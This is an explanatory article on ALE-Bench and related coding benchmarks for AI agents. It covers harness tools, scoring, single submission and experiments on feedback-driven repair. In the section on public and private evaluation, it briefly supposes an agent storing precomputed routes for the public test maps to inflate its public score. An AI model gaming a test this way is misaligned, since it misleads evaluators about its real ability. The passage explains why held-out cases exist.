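# Test-run, input-generation and visualiser tools in coding benchmarks for AI agents

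## The tools and the single submission

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic grading, so that researchers can compare different artificial intelligence (AI) systems on the same tasks. In the simplest kind, a system reads a problem and writes a program, and grading software runs that program on inputs the system has not seen. Some benchmarks also let the system run a draft, generate new test inputs, look at a picture of what the draft did, and revise it many times before submitting one version for the final grade.

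ALE-Bench (Algorithm Engineering Benchmark) is one of these. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues introduced it in *ALE-Bench* (2025). They work at the Japanese AI company Sakana AI, the University of Tokyo and AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests. The benchmark has 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC), and a "lite" version uses ten of them, leaning towards the harder ones. It is unrelated to "Agents' Last Exam", also shortened to ALE.

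### Models and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to compile or time a program. This software, called the harness (or, by many researchers, the scaffold), gives the model tools, passes their results back as text and decides when the run ends. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the community's shorthand for an agent as a model plus a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two together. A benchmark table that lists only model names therefore omits the harness, which also affects the scores.

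### Passing and scoring

Most coding benchmarks grade each task as a pass or a fail. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, are issues that users filed against popular Python projects. According to Anthropic, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the ones that already worked. A solution that passes every test cannot score any higher, and once the best models pass nearly every task, the benchmark no longer separates them. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running new models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, for that reason. Its *LiveCodeBench* page of September 2026 lists the top model at 90.5% and the next two within about a point of it.

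Each of AtCoder's heuristic contests poses one optimisation problem whose best answer nobody can compute in a reasonable time, and a program earns points according to how good its answers are. A conference poster by Imajuku and colleagues contrasts this with pass/fail testing through two invented examples. A program that goes from passing 16 of 67 tests to passing all 67 is finished, whereas one whose score has risen from 58.8 to 92.1 may well improve further. Other benchmarks besides ALE-Bench use problems of this sort. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) lists CO-Bench, with 36 combinatorial problems, HeuriGym, with nine from science and engineering, and FrontierOR, with 180 from the research literature.

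One example is problem ahc006, "Food Delivery", which AtCoder (2021) set in a 240-minute contest on 14 November 2021. The map is a square with coordinates from 0 to 800 and an office in the middle, at (400, 400). There are 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a customer. The program must choose exactly 50 of them and print a route that starts and ends at the office and reaches each chosen restaurant before its customer. The courier can carry any number of meals at once. The distance between two points is the horizontal difference plus the vertical difference, and T is the total length of the route. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* estimates that there are roughly 10^200 possible combinations, which is too many to check.

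The agent writes a program, which then has two seconds on each map to find a route by itself. Lecture slides by takumi152 (2025), *AtCoder Heuristic First-step Vol.1 講義スライド(山登り法・焼きなまし法編)*, explain two standard methods for finding a delivery route of this kind. In hill climbing, the program starts from some valid route, changes the order of a few visits, undoes the change if the route got worse, and repeats until time runs out. Simulated annealing uses the same loop, but with some probability the program keeps a change that made the route worse, which lets it escape from routes that no single small change can improve. Much of the agent's work is choosing such a method, deciding which small changes the program should try, and making the loop fast.

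For each map the score is

round(10^8 / (1000 + T)).

A route of length 4,000 therefore earns 100,000,000 / 5,000 = 20,000 points, and a program that did this on all 100 contest maps would total 2,000,000. The simplest program would take the first 50 orders on the list and deliver them one at a time. Its route would average about 54,000 on maps generated by the contest's rule, earning about 1,800 points per map.

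Real entries fall in between. Under wata's announcement of the contest, one entrant described a simple method: discard the orders far from the centre, then keep driving to whichever is nearest, a restaurant (until the courier has visited 50) or a customer whose meal is already on board. It scored 1,459,751 and came 189th of 522. If all 100 maps contributed equally, that score corresponds to a route of about 5,850 on each. Under the scoring formula, the same saving also earns more points on a shorter route. Cutting 100 from a route adds 216 points if the route was 5,850 long and 408 if it was 4,000.

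### One session, from the statement to the submission

A run on one ALE-Bench problem is called a session. Opening a session starts a clock set to the length of the original contest, which is four hours for ahc006. Imajuku and colleagues give the agent four actions: read the problem, test-run a program, visualise its output, and submit. The agent can repeat the first three in any order until time runs out. Reading the problem returns the statement with any images, the time and memory limits, and whether a higher or lower score is better.

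A test run executes the agent's program in a sandbox, an isolated copy of AtCoder's own judging environment. If the program does not compile, the agent gets the compiler's error message. Otherwise it gets a verdict and a score, along with the input, everything the program printed, the running time and the memory used. The verdict shows whether the program crashed, gave a wrongly formatted answer, or exceeded the time or memory limit. "Accepted" means only that the answer was valid and has a score, so on ahc006 both the 54,000-long route and the 4,000-long one are accepted.

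There are four operations under the heading of test run, and one of them does not run the program at all.

| Operation | What the agent supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation | A program | Verdicts and scores on a fixed set of cases: 50 in the full version, 5 in the lite version |
| Custom test run | A program and an input of its choice | The verdict, score, output, time and memory for that input |
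| Input generation | A random seed and, for some problems, extra settings | A new input, without a score |
| Generate and run | A program and a seed | A new input and the program's result on it |

Public evaluation is useful for comparing versions of a program. The entrant who came 189th tuned how many distant orders to discard, trying values from about 500 to 950. An agent with the same program could test each value on the same 50 maps and keep the best, and no value would have the advantage of easier maps.

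The running times also matter, because under the rules of ahc006 a single failed case sets the whole submission's score to zero. In experiments by Imajuku and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote programs that ran for up to 1.98 seconds against a 2-second limit. Small fluctuations in running time then pushed a few cases over the limit in the final grading, and the model scored zero on the problem.

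A custom test run lets the agent try its program on a map whose best answer is known. Suppose the agent builds a map on which 50 identical orders go from the office to the point (500, 400), while the other 950 sit in a far corner. The best route goes to that point and back, so T is 200 and the score is 83,333. No route can be shorter, since the contest's maps never place a restaurant and its customer less than 100 apart and the courier has to return to the office. If the program prints a route of length 260, it has a fault, even though the verdict is "accepted". A score of 17,000 on an ordinary map can't reveal a fault in this way, because the best possible score is unknown.

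Generating inputs without running a program on them lets an agent study the data. In ahc006, every coordinate is a random whole number from 0 to 800, each equally likely, and the generator redraws any order whose restaurant and customer are less than 100 apart. As a result, about 58 of the 1,000 orders lie wholly inside the central square that is half as wide as the map, slightly more than the 50 the program needs. This is a strong hint about where to look for a compact set. An agent with the generator can find the figure by counting, though a capable model could also derive it from the problem statement with some probability theory. Generating new inputs and running the program on them in one step then shows whether an improvement on the 50 public maps holds on others.

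The visualiser comes in two forms. One is a small program that draws a still image, which the agent can request along with a test run, though a few problems lack it. The other is a web page with animation and controls, which the session can serve to a browser on the same machine. For ahc006, human and AI entrants may have their programs print several routes in sequence. Only the last route counts. The earlier ones let viewers watch the search progress, and may even contain the wrong number of orders. The score for a map is a single number, but a drawing of the route can show that one remote restaurant requires a long detour, or that the courier crosses the same district three times.

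The harness determines whether any of the tools' output reaches the model. In Imajuku and colleagues' main revision experiments, the feedback on an accepted program consisted of the verdict, the total score and the score on each case. The sandbox also recorded the printed routes, running times and memory use, but the message template did not include them. An agent can also skip the tools altogether. The sample code on their poster opens a session, asks a model for a program and submits it directly for final grading.

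### Public and private evaluation

Submitting a program starts the private evaluation, which scores it on hidden cases. The agent can submit only once per session, and submitting ends the session, so it must choose its final program without seeing any results from the hidden cases.

The same generator produced the public and private cases, so on ahc006 both are random maps drawn by the rule above, and the private ones are not a harder kind of problem. The split protects against a program that fits the particular public maps. In principle, an agent could spend its four hours finding excellent routes for the 50 public maps and store them in its program, which would earn a very high public score even though the stored routes would be worthless on the private maps. Less blatant versions happen unintentionally, for instance when an agent tries a hundred settings and keeps the one that happened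 to suit those 50 maps.

In later work using the benchmark, *KAPSO* (2026) describes an agent system that sends the program with the highest public score to private evaluation. *Organon* (2026) uses public cases to search for and select programs, and private cases to check whether the gains carry over.

The full version of ALE-Bench uses the hidden test cases used to decide the original contest, typically hundreds for a short contest and thousands for a long one. For long contests, the lite version keeps only the first tenth of these cases.

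AtCoder lets human entrants resubmit without penalty, so they never faced the single-submission rule in this form. This applies to both its short contests, which last about four hours, and its long ones, which last one to two weeks. The rules for contest 032, a short one, require five minutes between submissions, and the rules for contest 025, a long one, require thirty. Entrants immediately see each submission's score on hidden cases. In long contests this score is provisional, and AtCoder later determines the final score by running each entrant's last submission on a larger, separate set of inputs.

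Short contests usually have no second set of test cases. According to the ahc006 problem statement, the highest score during the contest determines the ranking. Entrants could see their results on the cases that decided their place, change the program and try again. An agent on ALE-Bench has to infer how its program will score on the deciding cases from 50 public cases and any others it generates.

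### From score to performance

A total of 2,000,000 points on ahc006 cannot be compared with a total on a problem that uses a different scoring formula. To put all 40 problems on one scale, ALE-Bench uses AtCoder's "performance" measure. The benchmark adds up the program's private scores, finds the rank this total would have earned among the contest's human entrants, and looks up the performance for that rank. (For a few problems, it first rescales each case's score based on how the human entrants did on that case.) Most values lie between 0 and 3,500, and human entrants average about 1,260. AtCoder also computes contestants' long-term ratings from these values, but Imajuku and colleagues recommend average performance for AI systems because one very high result can inflate a rating.

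Performance depends only on rank, so the same improvement in score can raise it by different amounts. A slightly shorter route moves a program past dozens of entrants where many finished close together, but near the top it may not change the rank at all. When Imajuku and colleagues let four models revise their programs for up to four hours, OpenAI's o4-mini reached a performance of 2,472 on ahc006, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,456 and DeepSeek-R1 2,440, while GPT-4.1 mini reached only 1,322. These figures come from single runs, and ahc006 was one of the models' better problems; on ahc020, Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance was −70.

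Scores on this scale vary with the harness. On the ten lite problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 903 in OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, and 1,879 in ALE-Agent, which Imajuku and colleagues built for these contests. But ALE-Agent also generated around a thousand programs per problem, and its model use cost about $100 per problem, compared with about $3 for OpenHands, so the gap cannot be attributed to better tools. Scores have risen since 2025. *Organon* reports an average of 2,478.6 on the same ten problems in October 2026.

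The private score measures only how well the submitted program did. Suppose two agents both finish ahc006 with a performance of 2,450. One wrote a fast annealing program at the first attempt and hardly changed it. The other started with something close to the 189th-placed entrant's method, learned from test runs that it was discarding too many orders, saw in a drawing that the route doubled back, rewrote the search eighty times and picked the right version at the end. A third agent may have written the best program of the three in its second hour and then submitted a worse one.

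A score earned with tools measures several abilities at once: writing a program, testing it, diagnosing what is wrong, revising it and choosing which version to submit. A tool may help with only one of these, or take time that the agent could have spent better. The quantity of interest is the tool gain, which is the score with a tool available minus the score without it when everything else stays the same. ALE-Bench's first experiments were not set up to measure this gain for most of the tools. They relied almost entirely on text feedback from public evaluation, and Imajuku and colleagues say that they had not tested the input generator and the visualiser enough. The experiments therefore leave open how much most of the tools add, and to which abilities.

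## What running the program adds to a score

Researchers have studied the test run more than the input generator or the visualiser, because many coding benchmarks let a model see what happened when its program ran. Scores usually rise when models get this feedback, but it is harder to tell how much of the rise comes from the information in it and how much from having another attempt.

### From a failed run to an edit

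In each round, the harness automatically compiles and runs the program, then returns an error message, a verdict or a score. The model has to work out what is wrong and edit the program, and how hard this is depends on the feedback it receives.

In ahc006, the food-delivery problem, a model's first draft might use an undeclared variable. The compiler's error message identifies the variable and the line, and one small edit fixes the program. The next draft might compile but visit a customer before the restaurant. The verdict "wrong answer" shows that the program has a fault but little about where it is. If the third draft prints valid routes, the harness returns "accepted" and a total score for the 50 public maps, say 730,000 points. That score becomes useful a round later, when the model has changed one thing and can check whether the total went up or down.

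Harnesses also differ in how much detail they give the model about the same failure. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) passed on the text of compiler and runtime errors, but for wrong outputs it reported only that the program had compiled and failed the unit tests. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) showed the model the failing test, the expected output and the actual output. That kind of feedback is impossible on ahc006 because nobody knows the best route.

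Zhang and Kothari had four models revise programs up to ten times each for difficult exercises on LeetCode, a practice site with automatic grading. They counted a failure as fixed if the next version passed more tests.

| Failure | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | none occurred | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Runtime error | 24 of 29 (83%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Wrong answer | 192 of 572 (34%) | 215 of 612 (35%) |
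| Time limit exceeded | 22 of 118 (19%) | 24 of 112 (21%) |

This measure overstates how well the models fix compile errors. A program that does not compile passes no tests, so any later version that passes even one counts as a fix. But compile errors were rare. Wrong answers and timeouts made up about 95% of the failures, and the models fixed only a third of the wrong answers and a fifth of the timeouts.

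Two of the cases show why. On a problem called "Minimum Cost to Equalize Array", the harness showed OpenAI's o4-mini an input for which its program printed 122 instead of 118. The model widened the set of values its program considered, failed on a different input, widened the set again and passed. On "Longest Special Path II", DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit ten times in a row, and nine of its ten versions passed the same share of the tests. The timeout message included an instruction to reduce the algorithm's time complexity, but no information about which part was slow.

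### A model of one round

Some simple arithmetic helps in reading the experiments. Suppose a task has a right answer, and let

- p be the chance that the first program is right;
- d be the chance that feedback exposes the fault in a wrong program;
- r be the chance that the model then repairs it;
- f be the chance of a false alarm about a right program;
- b be the chance that the model then breaks it.

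The success rate after one round is

p + (1 − p)dr − pfb.

If p = 0.5, d = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3, then 50 of every 100 programs are correct at the start. Feedback exposes a fault in 30 of the other 50, and the model repairs 15 of those. Feedback also raises a false alarm about 5 of the correct programs, and the model breaks 1.5 of them on average. That leaves 63.5 correct programs, so the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.635.

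The same feedback can lower the score of a stronger model. At these rates, a wrong program has a 30% chance of becoming right, and a right one has a 3% chance of becoming wrong. The gains and losses balance when about 91% of programs start out right. A model that starts at 95% would drop to just under 94%.

If the rates stayed the same, a second round would take the example from 63.5% to about 72.5%. In practice the rates probably get worse, because the easy faults get fixed first.

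The rates depend on where the feedback comes from. A compiler flags every compile error and never flags a program that compiles. Tests the agent writes itself can miss faults or reject correct programs. Zhang and Kothari used LeetCode's official tests both for feedback and for deciding success, and stopped as soon as a program passed. Those tests flagged every wrong program and no correct one, so the success rate could not fall. An agent on ALE-Bench has no such guarantee, because the public cases don't decide its final score.

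A weakness of the formula is that r, the chance of repair, includes both repairs made because the message pointed to the fault and repairs made by luck on another try. Only an experiment in which some models revise without feedback can separate the two.

Much of this reasoning also applies to problems like ahc006, where programs are better or worse rather than right or wrong. A revision that breaks the program matters less there, because the harness can discard it and keep the best-scoring version.

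### ALE-Bench: one shot against four hours

In 2025, Imajuku and colleagues compared two settings on all 40 ALE-Bench problems. In the one-shot setting, the model wrote a C++ program and the harness ran it on the public cases. If the program was accepted, it went straight to private evaluation. If it failed, the model received the error and wrote another program, up to five in all.

In the other setting, four models kept revising their programs for up to four hours per problem, even after one had been accepted. The full record of attempts would not have fitted into a model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. For each new version, the harness therefore supplied the problem statement, the model's summary of its earlier attempts, and the best and latest programs with their public scores.

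| Model | One-shot performance | After up to four hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1,520 | +679 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,352 | +520 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1,217 | +448 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 760 | 1,220 | +460 |

"High" refers to o4-mini's reasoning setting. All four models went from well below the human average of about 1,260 to roughly level with it or above.

These differences don't measure the gain from test runs alone, because the models also had far more resources in the longer setting. o4-mini-high wrote more than a hundred programs per problem, compared with at most five in the shorter setting, and its cost per problem rose from about 4 cents to $7.17. The harness then submitted the accepted program with the highest public score. Choosing the best of a hundred programs raises a score even if the model ignores all the feedback.

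The table also leaves out part of what running the program adds to a score, because the one-shot setting already included test runs. The harness ran each program, reported its errors and let the model repair them, so the 841 already includes any gain from error messages. The table shows what happened after the first valid program, when the model had numerical scores, many more attempts and a choice of versions. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the 679 points.

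On ahc041, o4-mini-high's public score rose throughout the four-hour run, with significant gains in the middle, and its program grew longer. On ahc045, its score barely moved. All six problems on which the model reached a performance of 2,000 came from short contests and suited simulated annealing. A score alone should be most useful for that kind of program, because a model can change one setting or one type of move, check the total, and keep the change if it helped.

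o4-mini-high gained more on short contests (811 points, against 499 on long ones), while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more on long contests (613 points, against 451 on short ones).

An agent may also have the tool but make little use of it. In OpenHands, o4-mini-high could compile and run its own code and request a public evaluation, but it averaged 859 on the ten lite problems. It averaged 1,411 in the four-hour revision loop, which kept prompting it for another version until time ran out. It spent about $2.26 per problem in OpenHands and $7.22 in the loop, and Imajuku and colleagues infer from the costs that agents in OpenHands often quit early.

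### What another attempt would have earned anyway

Nogueira and colleagues measured the effect of feedback on ordinary pass/fail problems. They tested six models, most of them small, on 1,651 contest problems in five programming languages. A model whose program failed could revise it twice. On average, the share of programs that passed rose by 5 percentage points.

Most of this came from a 4-point fall in compile errors. Runtime errors, wrong outputs and timeouts changed much less. The effect was strongest in Rust, which has a strict compiler and detailed error messages. Compile errors in Rust fell by 8 points, and the share of programs that passed rose by 6. Wrong outputs in Rust rose by 3 points, presumably because some programs that now compiled had other faults. On ALE-Bench, the one-shot setting had already dealt with most compile errors, so PROBE and ALE-Bench measure largely different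 things.

In PROBE, two rounds of feedback raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate by 4 points. Its first-try success rate was about 59%, weighted by the number of problems at each difficulty level, so the feedback repaired about a tenth of its failures. When the model wrote five independent programs for each problem, at least one passed on about 69% of the problems. The first extra attempts help the most, so two fresh programs in place of the two revisions would have added roughly 5 points or more. For this model, the feedback messages seem to have added little beyond the extra attempts. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, two rounds of feedback added 5 points, while writing five independent programs instead of one added less than 6, so its revisions may have helped more than the same number of fresh attempts.

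Zhang and Kothari report a much larger improvement, at least partly because of how they chose their problems. They first gave each model one attempt at each of 450 LeetCode problems in Python and one in Java, then ran the feedback loop on the 32 problems the models had failed most often. DeepSeek-R1 had solved 84% of the 450 problems in Python at the first attempt, but none of the 32. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, it solved 22 of them (68.8%).

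Selecting problems because a model failed them guarantees a low starting score. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It fails about 30 on the first run. If it retries those 30 without feedback, it solves about 21. Its success rate on them rises from zero to 70% even though the model hasn't changed, because the first failures were partly due to chance.

Allowing ten attempts makes this worse, because a model with only an 11% chance on each independent attempt would solve about 69% of problems within ten tries (1 − 0.89^10 ≈ 0.69), which matches DeepSeek-R1's result. The experiment can't rule out chance because it had no group that made ten attempts without feedback. The feedback may still have helped, since the 32 problems surely vary in difficulty and the model may have been unable to solve some of them without it.

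Zhang and Kothari also raised the sampling temperature from 0.1 for the first attempts, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, to 0.9 for the feedback loop, which makes successive attempts more varied. Their headline figure of 68.8% is the highest success rate from nine combinations of settings they tried for DeepSeek-R1 in the loop. The lowest was 56.2%.

Some of their evidence suggests that models differ in how well they use feedback. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, fixed more than half of their wrong answers, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini fixed between 24% and 31% and mostly stopped improving after one or two rounds. But the reasoning models may simply be better at fresh attempts, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

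Part of the feedback can help before a program runs. The timeout message included a one-line instruction to reduce the algorithm's time complexity. When Zhang and Kothari added that line to the first prompt on 200 problems, all four models produced fewer unsuccessful Java programs.

### Revising without feedback

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that PROBE and the LeetCode experiment lack. It tested two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad's 2026 contests. For each problem, the models received eight starting programs that the official judge had already scored, and they could revise each program up to eight times under different conditions.

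In one condition, the model received only its previous code and a request to improve it. In another, it also received the official judge's verdict and score. In a third, the feedback came from ARBITER, a model that Deng and colleagues trained to find faults. ARBITER can run programs on tests it writes, but it has no access to the hidden tests or a correct solution. It returns a verdict and an explanation of the suspected fault.

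There are two ways of scoring the results. Best@8 allows eight submissions to the judge and keeps the highest score. Best@1 allows one, so the choice of version matters:

- with previous code only, the submission is the eighth revision;
- with the judge's feedback, it is the first revision, because asking for another verdict would use up another submission;
- with ARBITER, it is the first version that ARBITER accepts, or the eighth revision if it accepts none.

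Starting programs that already had full marks kept them in every condition. The table averages results over 30 problems, each worth 100 points.

| Feedback | Qwen, Best@1 | Qwen, Best@8 | GPT-OSS, Best@1 | GPT-OSS, Best@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 40.4 | 40.4 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Previous code only | 29.7 | 52.7 | 57.9 | 62.8 |
| Judge's verdict and score | 39.5 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 68.3 |
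| ARBITER's verdict and explanation | 53.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 71.0 |

With eight submissions, GPT-OSS gained 16.7 points by revising without feedback, and the judge's verdict and score added another 5.5. Qwen gained 12.3 points without feedback and another 3.1 with it. So at least three quarters of each model's total gain appeared without the judge's feedback, though a before-and-after comparison would credit all of it to that feedback.

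However, Best@8 overstates how well models do without feedback, because finding the best of eight versions requires the judge. On Best@1, which removes that help, Qwen averaged 29.7 after eight revisions without feedback, well below the 40.4 it started from. It had often written a better version and then revised it into a worse one. In the formula, revising without feedback is equivalent to a false alarm about every program, faulty or not. A verdict helps here mainly by letting the model know when to stop. GPT-OSS did much less damage to its own programs and finished well above its starting score.

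The Best@1 figures for previous code and for the judge do not fairly test feedback, because one was measured after eight revisions and the other after a single revision. The amount of computation also differs across the table, and ARBITER's own computation comes on top of that.

ARBITER's error rates give an idea of realistic values for d and f. When it reviewed GPT-OSS's revisions, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty programs and rejected 2.8% of the correct ones, so d is about 0.90 and f about 0.03. With these values in the earlier example and the others unchanged, the success rate after one round rises from 0.635 to 0.72.

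Such a reviewer is useful partly because it can run code. Before its special training, the model underlying ARBITER produced a valid input that broke a faulty program in 16.1% of cases when it could only read the code. A sandbox and a harness for using it raised this to 40.6%, and training then raised it to 62.7%. Explaining a fault seems to help with repairs more than providing a failing input. In ten of twelve comparisons, models did better with ARBITER's verdict and explanation than with its verdict and the code for generating a failing input. In a manual check of 163 correct explanations of real bugs, 82% pointed to the responsible code and 54% also gave a fix.

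### Whether the content of the feedback matters

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested whether feedback must match the fault to help models repair programs that control robots. Its main experiment compared advice written for the type of failure that had occurred with advice written for a different type. The success rates differed by 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.3 to +4.8. Good advice may therefore work as general guidance on the task, even when it doesn't match the fault. In a later test on 252 failures, placebo feedback, which contained no useful advice, led to a repair rate 29.8 points lower than discarding the program and writing a new one.

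Small code models seem to gain little from feedback of any kind. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), models that were shown only their failed program did worse than models that started afresh. Adding facts about the failure brought them level, but no higher. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) finds that feedback harmed its smallest models. A failed program in the prompt may lead a weak model to repeat the same mistaken approach. The same paper cites recent work in which much larger models did only slightly worse when forbidden to run code.

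A model's memory of earlier rounds may also affect its score. In *A-PROS*, Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) submitted programs for 367 contest problems to the live judge on Codeforces, a programming contest site. A second model commented on each failure. After three revisions, the systems built on GPT-5 had solved between 85 and 90 problems, up from 39. On a subset of 47 problems, *A-PROS* also compared systems that kept the whole conversation with ones that started each revision without it. Keeping the conversation raised the share of solved problems by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points and cut repeated errors to about a third. But the gain in solved problems amounts to four or five problems, and the confidence intervals reach down to zero. In ALE-Bench's four-hour runs, DeepSeek-R1 often failed to write the summary meant to carry its work forward, so it made little progress on some problems.

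The most direct way to measure a tool's effect is to remove it. *AutoformBench* (2026) does this for translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It first removes the whole agent loop, then keeps the loop and removes individual tools. Removing the build tool, which compiles the Lean code and reports errors, had a comparatively large effect, particularly on Google's Gemini. Lean suits this tool unusually well because its compiler checks every step of a proof. On ahc006, a compiler can confirm only that the program is valid C++, not that its routes are short. A comparable experiment on ALE-Bench would withhold the public scores but give the model the same four hours and number of attempts.

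## Testing on inputs the agent generates

A full ALE-Bench problem has 50 public cases, and the lite version has only five. Both are small samples of the inputs a program may receive in the final grading. An agent can test on more by generating inputs itself. How much this helps depends on whether the new inputs expose faults that the public cases miss, and whether the agent can recognise a wrong output.

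### Ways to make a new input

The easiest way for an agent to get a new test input is to draw one from a generator that the benchmark supplies. On ahc006, the food-delivery problem, Imajuku and colleagues needed about ten seconds to run a program on 50 cases, 13 at a time. At that rate, running it on 300 new maps would take about a minute.

An agent can also write an edge case by hand. Suppose a program for ahc006 divides by each location's distance from the office, so it crashes when a location falls exactly on the office at (400, 400). A map has 2,000 locations on an 801 by 801 grid, so this happens in about 0.3% of random maps, and an agent would have to draw about 320 of them, on average, to see the crash. If the agent thinks of this case, it can put a restaurant at (400, 400) and trigger the crash with a single test.

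If there is no generator, the agent can write one. The problem statement of ahc006 gives the full rule for generating inputs, which takes only a few lines of code, but a small mistake matters. If the agent forgets to redraw orders whose restaurant and customer are less than 100 apart, nearly 30 of the 1,000 orders on each map will be shorter than the contest allows. The program needs only 50 orders, so an agent that tunes it on these maps will teach it to look for short orders that don't exist in the final grading.

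These methods require different skills. To use a supplied generator, an agent mostly has to decide to ask for more cases. To build an awkward case, it has to imagine how a program could break, which is hard for models. The model underlying Deng and colleagues' ARBITER built such a case for only about one in six faulty programs when it could not run code. To write a generator, an agent has to read the rules carefully. When a benchmark supplies the generator, its scores don't reflect that last skill.

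This also affects the tool gain, the difference in score that the tool makes. Without the generator, a capable model that could run its own code on ahc006 would probably write a replacement in a minute or two, and its score would hardly change. The gain should be larger on a problem whose statement doesn't give the rule for making inputs, or in a harness that runs only the model's finished solutions.

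### Knowing whether the output is right

After an agent runs its program on a new input, it still has to judge whether the output is good. Software testers call a way of judging this an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one for a new input the oracle problem.

ALE-Bench largely solves this problem for the agent by supplying a scorer. On ahc006, the agent never learns the best possible route, but it can still tell which of two programs did better on the same map by comparing their scores.

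A pass/fail problem usually gives the correct outputs for only a few sample inputs. For example, a version of the delivery problem might give the program a list of orders and ask for the exact length of the shortest route for delivering them all. If the program prints 2,310 for a new list, the agent can't tell whether that is right.

Contest programmers often get around this with a reference program, which is slow but simple enough to get right easily. With four orders there are eight stops, and 8!/2^4 = 2,520 sequences visit each restaurant before its customer. A reference program can try all of them and print the shortest length. The agent then runs its own solution and the reference program on thousands of small random inputs. If their outputs differ, at least one program is wrong.

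This method can miss two kinds of fault. With 50 orders there are about 10^143 possible sequences, so the reference program works only on small inputs and can't reveal a fault that appears only on large ones, such as a number growing too big for its variable. The two programs may also share a mistake. For example, if the agent misreads the statement and measures distances in a straight line, both programs will give the same wrong answer.

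Writing a grader can take substantial work even when the scoring rules are public. In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) worked on past rounds of Hash Code, a team contest that Google used to run. They wrote their own grader for each round because the contest server strictly limited how often a team could have an entry scored. For the 2016 round, writing the grader and a basic solution was "a significant undertaking" and took 415 lines of Python.

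Agents in ALE-Bench don't have to build their own input generator or grader. AtCoder likewise gives human contestants an input generator and a program that reproduces most of the official scoring, so the comparison between agents and contestants is fairer. However, a high score on ALE-Bench is not evidence that an agent could have built the grader itself, which it might have to do for an optimisation problem at a company.

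### How many cases it takes to catch a fault

Suppose a fault makes a program fail on a share q of all inputs. The chance that it shows up at least once in n random inputs is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If a fault appears in 1% of cases (q = 1%), the five public cases of the lite version would have a 5% chance of catching it, and the 50 cases of the full version would have a 39% chance. Generating 300 cases raises the chance to 95%. In general, an agent needs about 3/q cases for a 95% chance of catching a fault. The crash at the office would take nearly 1,000 random maps to catch with that probability, but an agent could also catch it with a single map built by hand.

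The formula assumes that the agent draws its cases independently, from the same source as the final cases, and that it can see each failure. The agent can see crashes, invalid outputs and timeouts in the verdict, but not a fault that only makes the route 5% longer on some maps, because the verdict is still "accepted".

The formula helps explain two of the worst results in ALE-Bench's first experiments. In the four-hour revision runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a performance of 123 on ahc012 and −70 on ahc020, while o4-mini-high reached 2,236 and 2,545 on the same problems. Imajuku and colleagues traced Gemini's lowest results to programs that ran for up to 1.98 of the 2 seconds allowed. These programs passed the public cases but exceeded the time limit on a few private ones.

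Imajuku and colleagues don't give the rate of these overruns, but a program that overran on 1% of cases would pass all 50 public cases 61% of the time. On 100 private cases, it would have a 63% chance of at least one overrun. So in about 38% of attempts, the program would pass every public case and then score zero.

The revision loop may even have favoured programs like these. The harness submitted the accepted program with the highest public score, and a program that improves its answer until time runs out usually scores slightly higher if it stops later.

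More test runs would have made an overrun more likely to show up, but they didn't need new inputs. The overrun depended on the timing of a particular run, so a second run on the same 50 maps would have been as informative as a first run on 50 new ones. The running times would have been more informative still. A 1% overrun rate is quite possible even when all 50 cases are accepted, whereas a single reading of 1.98 seconds shows that the program is close to the time limit. The harness didn't pass the running times to the model, but a model that had seen them could have made its program stop at 1.8 seconds, probably lowering its score only slightly.

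Gemini averaged about 1,422 on the other 38 problems, but the two failures lowered its overall average to 1,352.

### Whether their own tests help agents fix software

A bug fix in a real project is harder to test than a solution to either kind of contest problem, because there is no scorer and usually no simple reference program. The agent has a description of the bug and the project's existing tests, which missed it. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do in this situation, using recorded runs of six models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every model used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Its standard prompt advises the model to test edge cases, but the model decides whether and how to do so.

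Chen and colleagues counted how often each model created at least one new test file, and how many assertions and print statements those files contained. An assertion checks a condition and stops the test if it is false, while a print statement displays a value for the model to read. The researchers did not count print statements that only display fixed text.

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved | Prints per assertion |
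|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 5.0 |

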